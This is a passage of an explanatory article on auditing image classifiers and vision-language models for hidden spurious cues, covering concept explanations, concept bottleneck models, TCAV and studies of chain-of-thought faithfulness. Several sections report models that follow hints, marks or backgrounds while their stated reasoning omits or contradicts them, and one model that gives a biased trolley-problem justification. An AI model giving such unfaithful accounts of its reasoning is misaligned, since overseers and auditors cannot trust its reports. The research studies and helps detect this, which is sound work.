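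A cue without a column can stay in the residual, the part of A that SWᵀ fails to reconstruct. It can also enter the concept vectors of phrases that tend to occur with it, and it then appears in the explanation under those phrases.

A small residual can still contain an important cue. If a is the true list of averaged activations and â the reconstructed one, the error in the score of class c is w_c · (a − â). This error can be large even when a and â are close, if the classifier gives the missing direction a large weight. Bhusal and colleagues show this with images of trains that a network had classified correctly. When they replaced the true activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, the network's final layer recognised only 40% of the trains. NMF prioritises whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what decides the class. Leaving out a watermark that appears on a few pictures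 could therefore barely affect the fit, even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

To explain a new image, LAD keeps W and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reconstruct the image's activations. It no longer uses CLIP. Akash and colleagues present this as a safeguard, because a phrase that CLIP scored high but the activations don't support gets little weight. That should help remove false phrases, but it can't add a missing one, so any activity the watermark causes is attributed to whichever named concepts fit it best.

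### A watermark under another name

The following example is a derivation from invented numbers, not an experimental result. Suppose a classifier's score for "carton" is

score = b + 3w,

where b is 1 if box edges are visible and 0 if not, and w is the same for the watermark. Of 100 images, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only the edges and 10 have only the watermark. The vocabulary contains "box edges" but nothing for the watermark, so the explanation has to fit the score with b and a constant.

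Each cue appears in half of the images, so each has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The least-squares weight for b is therefore

1 + 3 × (0.15 / 0.25) = 2.8.

The fitted weight for the edges is 2.8, but the classifier's true weight for them is 1. The other 1.8 comes from the watermark. The fitted constant is 0.6, and the fit explains 2.8² × 0.25 = 1.96 of the score's variance of 3.4, or 58%.

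| Image shows | Images | True score | Fitted score | Residual | "Box edges" after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and watermark | 40 | 4 | 3.4 | +0.6 | 1.21 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Edges only | 10 | 1 | 3.4 | −2.4 | 0.14 |
| Watermark only | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | +2.4 | 0.86 |

The residual averages +0.96 for images with the watermark and −0.96 for those without. An auditor who looked at the images with the largest residuals would find ten pictures with a watermark and no visible box edges. Some methods for repairing incomplete explanations use this kind of warning.

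The last column copies LAD's step for new images. It keeps the weight of 2.8 and finds how much "box edges" would reproduce the true score, with negative amounts set to 0. A picture with only the watermark gets 0.86, and one with only box edges gets 0.14. The concept is still called "box edges", but it now mainly detects the watermark. Refitting has also removed the warning, because the score now matches exactly for every image except those with neither cue. In a real network, some residual would remain because 25 concepts can't match all of the hundreds of activations. Unlike the fit in this example, LAD's has no constant, and leaving it out here would raise the weight for "box edges" to 3.4.

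If the edges and the watermark always occurred together, the score would be 4 when both were present and 0 otherwise. The fit would give "box edges" a weight of 4 and leave no residual. No statistic computed from those images could separate the two cues. Someone would have to add or remove the watermark and see whether the score changes.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Akash and colleagues test LAD with two scores common in this literature, deletion and insertion. As Bhusal and colleagues define them, the deletion score measures how fast accuracy drops as one removes concepts from the activations, most important first. It is the area over the accuracy curve, so a higher score means a faster drop. The insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as one adds the concepts back to blank activations. Deletion is meant to show that the concepts are necessary for the answer, and insertion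 that they are sufficient.

| Images | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| | FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| | CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| | LAD with learned amounts instead of CLIP scores | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| Retinal photographs | LAD | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| | FACE | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| | CRAFT | 0.980 | 0.850 |
| Skin photographs | LAD | 0.980 | 0.418 |
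| | FACE | 0.790 | 0.254 |
| | CRAFT | 0.940 | 0.366 |

Leaving out cues that have no phrase may be one cause of the gap between 0.902 and 0.939 on ImageNet, and Akash and colleagues offer a similar explanation. FACE's factors can take up any direction that affects the decision, while LAD recovers only the part that its phrases cover. But there are other causes. A method that captures the same evidence in fewer concepts also gets a higher deletion score, because accuracy drops sooner.

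The other results don't fit the idea that deletion measures how many cues an explanation covers. On retinal photographs, LAD is limited to its phrases, yet it scores well above FACE. Akash and colleagues suggest that signs of eye disease occupy small, distinct regions that LAD's phrases match well. On ImageNet, the version with learned amounts can represent any cue, including a watermark, yet it has the lowest score. The researchers conclude that the words guide the method towards directions that the classifier uses. But FACE gets the highest score without any words, so words can't be essential for finding those directions.

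Using more phrases also raises the deletion score. On ImageNet, LAD scored 0.860 with 10 phrases per class and 0.956 with 100. Over the same range, the reconstruction error went from 1.477 to 1.483, then 1.543, then 1.382, so the deletion score improved even where the concepts reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

A high score doesn't rule out a missing cue either. In the derived example, removing "box edges" from the fitted score lowers it by 2.8, but removing the edges from the picture would lower the classifier's score by only 1. The test would therefore attribute much of the watermark's effect to the edges. An average over many classes can also hide a failure on one of them. If LAD's deletion score for cartons were 0 instead of 0.9, its average over 500 classes would fall by less than 0.002. Planting known cues would be the direct way to count how often LAD misses one, but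 none of the experiments does this.

A low deletion score can warn that an explanation lacks something important, as LAD's apparently did on photographs of skin lesions. LAD scored only 0.418 there, and the concept maps suggest why. "Irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the edge of a mole, while its pigmented centre stayed blank. Akash and colleagues conclude that removing these concepts left most of the classifier's evidence in place. But FACE and CRAFT, which don't depend on phrases, scored even lower, so the vocabulary may not be the main reason for LAD's low score.

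LAD's results on a vision transformer may include a mislabeled cue. In an image of a crocodile, the map for the concept "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around the animal. If the classifier relied on the water, readers of this explanation could miss it, because "cold blooded" sounds like a fact about crocodiles. The maps for this network were generally diffuse, so they can't show that it did. The deletion score can't determine this either, because the network's final layer uses a separate summary of the image that the test leaves intact.

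### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the explanation into the classifier. It scores an image for each concept on a list, then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. In the original version, experts choose the concepts and people label every training image for each one. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the experts with a language model and the human labels with CLIP's scores.

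They give GPT-3 three prompts for each class, asking for its most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second prompt invites context, so a feeder could well appear on the list for hummingbirds. But for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, they use only the prompt about features. That vocabulary is therefore unlikely to include habitat, even though habitat is an obvious shortcut for recognising birds.

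Five filters follow. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of what each could remove, inferred from the rule.

| What the filter removes | Cut-off | Cue at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long phrases | More than 30 characters | "Chinese characters across the middle" |
| Phrases close to a class name | Similarity above 0.85 | Written text that names the class |
| Phrases close to another phrase | Similarity above 0.9 | A cue described much like a real feature |
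| Phrases that CLIP doesn't find in the training images | Average of the five highest scores, with a limit set for each dataset | A cue that CLIP can't recognise |
| Phrases that the network's activations don't match | Similarity below 0.45 | A cue that CLIP scores inconsistently |

The fourth filter uses the five best-matching images instead of the average image, so it is less likely than LAD's ranking to discard rare cues. The filters have sensible purposes. The one for class names, for instance, prevents a model from giving "cat" as its reason for classifying an image as a cat. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) largely follows the same rules.

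On ImageNet, the filters cut the list from 9,087 phrases to 4,380. Oikarinen and colleagues switched them off one at a time, and accuracy hardly changed: without the class-name filter, for example, it was 71.93% instead of 71.89%. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether an important phrase is missing. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-3 may fail to list important concepts and that some, such as the fine patterns that separate two species of snake, are hard to put into words. They recommend working with a human expert, and using other methods in specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP may do badly.

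A cue that isn't on a concept bottleneck model's list of concepts can still affect its answer. The final layer receives only the concept scores, but those scores can contain far more information than the concepts' names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random ones, each a random weighted sum of the network's activations. With enough of these, the classifier was almost as accurate as with real concepts.

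Suppose the activations vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Vz, where V is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers. The random concept scores are then c = Pa = (PV)z. With at least m random scores, the final layer can almost always recover z, and therefore all the activations, from c. It can then classify as the original network did. If the original network used a watermark, the new one can use it too, with its effect spread over concepts called "brown colour" and "flat surface".

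The names can also be wrong from the start. When CLIP or a similar model labels the training images for a concept, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but consistent ones don't. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. The CBM would then learn to detect water under the name "boat".

They measured such errors on synthetic images of simple objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts are known. They compared two final layers. One had learned to predict the class from the CBM's concept scores, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should also give the right class when applied to them.

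With CLIP's labels, the learned layer got 99% right and the correct rule only 54%. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, the figures were 100% and 4%, where guessing would give about 3%. When the researchers instead randomly changed a quarter of the true labels to wrong ones, the correct rule still got 98%. The learned layers had therefore used scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after, and their near-perfect accuracy did not reveal the problem. The errors are probably smaller on ordinary pictures, because geometric shapes on white backgrounds are unusual input for models trained on photographs.

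These results also show the limits of a stricter vocabulary. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, want to stop CBMs from recognising a tiger by the jungle. They describe each class only by attributes such as colour, shape and texture, so "jungle" is not one of the concepts, and they score each class only on its own descriptions. But if CLIP's score for "orange and black stripes" rises whenever the background suggests a tiger, the jungle can still affect the prediction, and the explanation no longer has a concept that would show this.

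## Vision-language models that explain their own answers

VLMs that explain their own answers have no fixed concept vocabulary, so they could mention any cue they have words for, including a hospital tag or a line of Chinese characters. In experiments, though, they often leave out the cue that changed their answer.

### Why the reason can omit the cause

A VLM generates both its answer and its explanation one piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. Developers train it on text that people wrote, and then usually on responses that people prefer. People who explain why a bird is a gull tend to mention its beak and wings, so the model learns to mention them too. It can give this explanation even when its answer came from the sea behind the bird, because nothing in this training checks which cue it used.

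Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may not follow from this text, because a hidden factor can influence both, as Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

A model's answer may also be largely fixed before it writes its reasoning. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of 18 VLMs at successive points and measured how probable each answer was. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the later text mostly reinforced it. On mathematical diagrams, however, models trained specifically for reasoning gained accuracy from the later steps, so the text sometimes contributes to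 the answer.

The problem extends to medicine. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) warn that VLMs often give plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer. They add that existing evaluations score accuracy or format instead, so they rarely catch this.

### How often VLMs fall for spurious cues

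Leaving a spurious cue out of an explanation matters more if VLMs still use such cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues collected examples in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, starting from 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then proposed spurious cues that might explain its errors, and people accepted 194 of these cases. For instance, an umbrella can lead a model to answer "rainy" when the image shows sunshine.

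To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without for each case. They kept a case if the accuracy of at least one of three models differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two sets. The benchmark consists of the 124 spurious correlations that remained.

On the 124 original questions, the best of 15 models got 35.0% right, compared with 40.7% for guessing. This score exaggerates how poorly the models do, because GPT-4o had already failed every question. The generated images are a fairer test for the other models. The best of these, o4-mini, got 50.5% right on them, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The cue doesn't account for all of that difference, since the ordinary questions show other scenes.

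SpuriVerse doesn't measure how common such errors are. The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions, but these figures are minimums, because a case counted only if GPT-4o proposed the cue and people agreed. All 15 models are now old.

Asking for a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions only from 16% to 25%, left a Qwen model's at 38% and lowered a Llama model's from 35% to 33%. A prompt that warned of spurious cues and asked the model to describe them before answering raised accuracy to between 42% and 52%. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the models' usual accuracy depends on shortcuts. Another possible reason for the drop is that the obvious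 answer was always wrong in the new training images, so the model learned to avoid it.

An earlier benchmark, *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), covers nine types of spurious correlation, including background, lighting and viewing angle. Its 2,400 questions use images that CLIP misclassified, and they describe objects without naming them. For an image of a boot beside mouthwash in a bathroom, the options include "a footwear object" and "a container for liquids", which describes the mouthwash. Yang and colleagues object that choosing a spurious description doesn't prove that the model used that feature to recognise the object. The same objection applies to any test that treats a model's statement about a cue as evidence that the model relies on it.

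### Pairs of questions with a bias

Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the cue themselves. They took 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They made two versions of each question, q⁺ with an added bias that favours the right answer and q⁻ with one that favours the wrong answer. They used three kinds of bias, each in the text and in the image.

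| Kind of bias | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A line that suggests an answer | A hint written over the picture |
| Mark | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | The left-right arrangement of the objects |

The accuracy gap is the accuracy on all the q⁺ versions minus the accuracy on all the q⁻ versions. To test whether a gap could be chance, let a be the number of pairs in which the model gets only q⁺ right and b the number in which it gets only q⁻ right. The test statistic is

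χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b).

With invented counts of a = 25 and b = 5, the gap over 100 pairs is 20 points and χ² is 13.3, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers analysed the reasoning only where the gap was significant, so they knew the bias had influenced the model.

GPT-4.1 then labeled each chain of thought "relied" if it gave the bias as at least part of the reason for the answer, "discarded" if it mentioned the bias but didn't base the answer on it, and "unmentioned" if it didn't mention the bias. Only "relied" counts as faithful, because the mention rate covers only pairs in which the model got q⁺ right and q⁻ wrong.

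The study covered twelve VLMs. Four of them (QVQ, o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models) were trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for final answers that a program can check. These four mentioned biases much more often than the other eight, whose mention rate was effectively zero however large the gap, and they also had smaller gaps. But they mentioned biases in the image less often than biases in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object. The true rates for o4-mini and Gemini may be higher, because their makers don't release the full chain of thought.

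Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention cues that sound reasonable to use, such as a hint, and leave out those that don't, such as an object's box being thicker. This is consistent with models being trained on reasons people give, though the researchers don't claim to have a theory of it. A model might also be unable to put the thickness of a box into words, even though it affects the answer. The mention rate can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

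### Birds and hair colour

The same team tested Waterbirds and CelebA, two data sets with cues that nobody had added to the question. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond hair is more common among women. The images in these data sets don't come in pairs, so the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between images where the cue agrees with the class and images where it conflicts. The table shows six of the twelve models.

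| Model | Waterbirds, cue agrees / conflicts | Background given as a reason | CelebA, cue agrees / conflicts | Gender given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 64% | 76% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% / 36% | 94% | 94% / 87% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% / 62% | 88% | 93% / 85% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |
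| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

On Waterbirds, the rate at which explanations gave the background as a reason ranged from 41% to 94% across the twelve models. The four models trained by reinforcement learning had rates of 70% to 88%, so the advantage they had on the depth questions largely disappeared here. The contrast with CelebA fits the idea that models' explanations include reasonable cues, since habitat is a sensible clue to a bird's kind and gender is a poor clue to hair colour.

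But the zeros for CelebA are weaker evidence of omission than they appear. The gaps there are at most 10 points, compared with up to 64 on Waterbirds, so gender may have changed only a few answers. If so, leaving gender out of an explanation was usually correct. The blond men in the data may also differ from the blond women in ways other than gender, such as the exact shade of their hair.

LLaVA-CoT shows that a cue can mislead a model even when the model's explanation includes it. Its explanations included the background as a reason 94% of the time, but it got only 36% of the conflicting images right.

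### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

In some chains of thought, the reasoning supports one answer but the final answer is the other. One describes a refrigerator as smaller and farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning, and found it more often when the bias favoured the wrong answer, including in texts that never mentioned the bias. They therefore suggest using it as a warning sign when the chain of thought doesn't mention the cue.

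Inconsistent reasoning was less common with biases in the image than with biases in the text, and it was rare on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This makes it less useful for finding image biases, the kind that matters most to an auditor of image classifiers.

Fluent reasoning can also hide the conflict. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used mathematics problems whose images contained the whole question, and added a misleading hint as text, such as a professor's supposed answer. They then had a second model read the reasoning. In one test, they told it that there might be a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention a hint and asked whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image.

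For models without special reasoning training, the reader did better when it wasn't told about a hint, because the models' short texts often didn't match the picture. The hint appeared more often in the texts of reasoning-trained models, so a reader who was looking for it could find it. Uninformed readers often mistook these long, coherent texts for genuine visual reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original reader, so the difficulty probably wasn't due to a weak reader. An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a cue is in the same position as the uninformed reader.

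### Newer models and incomplete mentions

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) tests how models respond when the image and the text both contain a misleading cue. One task asks for the colour of a polygon, and marks in the image or a written hint favour a wrong option. The researchers used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues. When only the marks were present, the model chose the option they favoured in 44 cases and mentioned them in only 4 of those. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong option, it chose that option in 49 cases, and only 6 of its explanations mentioned neither cue.

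By the usual measure, the explanations had become far more open, while the answers had become slightly worse. Most explanations were still incomplete. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the written hint, 3 only the marks and 5 both. The marks were therefore missing from 41, although they alone had been enough to mislead the model in most scenes. An auditor who read about the hint might reasonably stop looking and miss the marks.

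The team also tested three recent commercial models with both cues present, again only on questions that each model got right without them.

| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Of these, mentioned neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygon colours | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
| | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygon colours | 15 of 36 | 2 |
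| | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygon colours | 20 of 42 | 0 |

Newer models can still follow a cue without mentioning it, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the task. The samples are too small to rank the models, and none of the three is its maker's strongest. These cues also explicitly suggest an answer, so the results may not apply to cues such as a background or a watermark.

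Asking models to be more open about their evidence didn't improve their answers. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell from 6 to 0 on 40 polygon scenes, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of the scenes. Across 12 combinations of model and task, this prompt increased the number of misled answers in seven and reduced it in three.

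### Attention in the right place, wrong words

*SPD-Faith Bench*, by Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), shows how a model's explanation can differ from a heatmap used to check it. The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of photographs in which the researchers changed an object's colour, moved an object or removed one. The models' task is to describe the differences.

Lv and colleagues compared the models' attention with the text. In some failures, little attention fell on the changed region, and the model apparently guessed. In others, attention fell on the right region, so a heatmap would look reassuring, but the text described the region wrongly. The attention maps don't prove that the region determined the answer, though, because a model can attend to something that has little effect on its output.

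The benchmark also includes separate questions about whether two images are the same and whether they are different. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of contradictory answers rose from 16.5% on easy pairs to 37.5% on hard ones, and for GPT-4o from 5.0% to 22.8%. For several open models, the share was lower on hard pairs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contradictions.

GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of image pairs with several differences, but scored 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the images. That score measures whether the text is true of the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues examine the same property and note that models can reach correct answers through steps that don't match the image. Being true of the picture is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a bird's beak accurately and still leave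 out the water that decided the answer.

### Stated rules and predictions

Another way to test a self-explanation is to have the model state a rule and then check its later answers against that rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs what share of an object's pixels must be red before the object counts as red. They then showed the models line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in. A model's answers match its rule if they name the colour at or above the stated threshold and "white" below it.

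GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong colour association. The models followed their rules much better for plain shapes. When the drawings had the same amount of colour, the difference between shapes and objects in their usual colour was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the other four models. With no colour added, those four still named an object's usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. The object's identity therefore affected the answers, but the models' rules, which were about pixels, left it out.

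Misjudging the coloured area doesn't explain this, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it closely. The 173 people in the study did not treat familiar objects differently from shapes. However, the paper's claim that people follow their rules is generous, because people who gave their threshold before seeing the drawings set it at 60% on average but switched at about 33%. They look consistent mainly when the researchers judge them by thresholds inferred from their answers. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the difference to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas.

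In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behaviour. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster. It named the film's genres, predicted what it would answer with both inputs, and stated whether the one it had was enough. The researchers then supplied the other input.

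The typical model predicted that its answer would change for 9.6% of the films, but its answer changed for 70.1%. Across four tasks, the actual rate of change was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two. The 70.1% figure includes any difference in the list of genres, but a looser criterion still gives 62.9%.

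The wording of the prompt accounts for part of the gap, because it told models that they could repeat their answer if the missing part would add nothing. Removing that sentence raised predicted change on the films from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models tested, still well below the actual rate. When models called their input insufficient, the answer then changed in 77.6% of cases, but they did so for only 13.9% of the films whose answer changed.

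Removing a whole poster is much cruder than removing a watermark, but an auditor could use the same design. She would ask the model whether its diagnosis would change without the hospital tag, then remove the tag to check its answer.

### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned biases more often in the depth questions, which gives some grounds for optimism, but the training hasn't made them robust. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that misleading captions or incorrect reasoning in the prompt still substantially reduced performance.

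The mention rate is also disputed as a measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might change the reasoning, which leads to the answer. The text would then contain real steps towards the answer, and a low mention rate would understate its faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the chain of thought, but it is little help to an auditor, who needs to know what influenced the reasoning.

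One part of the study by Javadov and colleagues favours self-reports. They split six camera views from a car into two halves, only one of which contained the evidence for each question. When a model's report singled out one half, that half contained the evidence in 97.3% of cases. When they instead inferred the half by checking which one reproduced the model's answer, they were right in 86.9% of cases. The test had only 55 questions, and a model can identify where the evidence is without having used it.

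The most direct case for self-explanations comes from text-only tasks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 language models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is

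gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80% to 84%, for instance, is a gain of 20%, because the explanation corrects a fifth of the errors. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

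Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models predicting the next answer got it wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results don't transfer directly to images. Each description listed a handful of features, such as age and blood pressure, so every cue the researchers varied was already named in the text, unlike scanner noise in an image.

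*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) applies a comparable check to images. It extracts the visual concepts that a VLM's explanation mentions, edits them in the image and checks how the answer and the explanation change. It found substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 questions. The method can expose a stated reason that the model didn't use, but it never edits a cue that the explanation leaves out, because it starts from the explanation.

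## Testing a list of suspected cues

The engineer with the knee network can list every cue she suspects and test each one, even if no explanation mentions it. For a cue she can add to an image, such as the hospital tag, the spurious score is the most direct test. She pastes the tag onto X-rays that lack it and counts how often the network's answer changes to "arthritis". Other cues are hard to add. She can't easily turn an X-ray from one machine into the X-ray that another machine would have taken of the same knee, but she can collect images from both machines, which is enough for a test on the network's activations.

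### From example images to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and called it TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It has five steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and a set of random images for comparison. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
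2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds a flat boundary between them. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept's side and scaled to length 1.
4. For each image x of class c, compute the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v:

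   S(x) = ∇h_c(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h_c is the rest of the network up to the score for class c, and the gradient ∇h_c lists how fast that score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (5, 4) for X-rays with a tag and (1, 1) for X-rays without one. If both groups scatter equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. The averages differ by (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). The engineer then computes the derivative for five arthritis images.

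| X-ray | Gradient of the "arthritis" score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| D | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| E | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means the concept shifts predictions towards the class, a low score means it shifts them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

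The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it measures how consistently a concept pushes towards a class but not how strongly. If all five derivatives were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8, although the tag would hardly affect the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead. Ignoring size matters most just before the final layer, where the gradient is the same list of weights w_c for every image. Every image then has the same derivative, w_c · v, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

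Even a random set of images produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random comparison images each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed. *E-TCAV* (2026), a variant, uses 30 repetitions.

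Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a case with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. To see what each network had learned, they tested it on pictures without captions. Accuracy stayed high for cabs, so the networks had mainly used the picture to recognize them. For cucumbers, accuracy depended on how often the training captions had been right. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results.

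Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. TCAV did much better on the same networks, but only because someone had already included "caption" among the concepts to test.

### What else the example images have in common

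The significance test can miss a flaw in the concept images because every repetition uses the same ones and replaces only the random images. If all the engineer's tagged X-rays came from one machine, the "tag" vector might partly represent that machine, and all 500 repetitions would still give consistent results.

One check is to sort other images by how closely their activations match the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example CEOs wore suits. The engineer could sort untagged X-rays by her "tag" vector and look for anything the top ones share. She could also use better comparison images, such as untagged X-rays from the same hospital and machine. Kim and colleagues compare stripes with dots and meshes instead of with random pictures, which isolates what is particular to stripes.

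*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three more ways concept vectors can mislead. Vectors for the same concept can affect the network differently in different layers, a vector can be entangled with other concepts, and a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. So a vector learned from tags in the top left corner might be a poor test for tags at the bottom right.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found that explanations of the same classifier could differ greatly depending on which collection of labelled example images was used. They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network relied on them. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. An audit can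 test more suspected cues than that, but someone has to shorten the results before anyone reads them.

### Concept vectors from text

Collecting images for every suspected cue is slow, particularly in medicine, where an expert may have to label them. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) makes the concept vectors from text instead. It trains a linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's activations, using images run through both models. A second map goes the other way, and the training penalises any difference between a point and the result of applying both maps to it. This penalty can also be computed for texts, for which the classifier has no activations. CLIP then turns a phrase such as "hospital tag" into a point in its space, and the first map turns that point into a concept vector v. Just before the final layer, the sensitivity of class c is w_c · v, so testing a new phrase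 requires no images.

Text2Concept (Moayeri et al., 2023) uses a linear map in the opposite direction, from the classifier's activations to CLIP's space. Nicolson and colleagues point out that such methods mostly aim to classify images by text descriptions, while their own method uses gradients to explain the existing classifier.

The TextCAVs paper tested its method on a planted cue in chest X-rays. The training data excluded every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. The suspected cues were 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports, ranked by how sensitive each class was to them.

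| Result for atelectasis | Ordinary training data | Biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |

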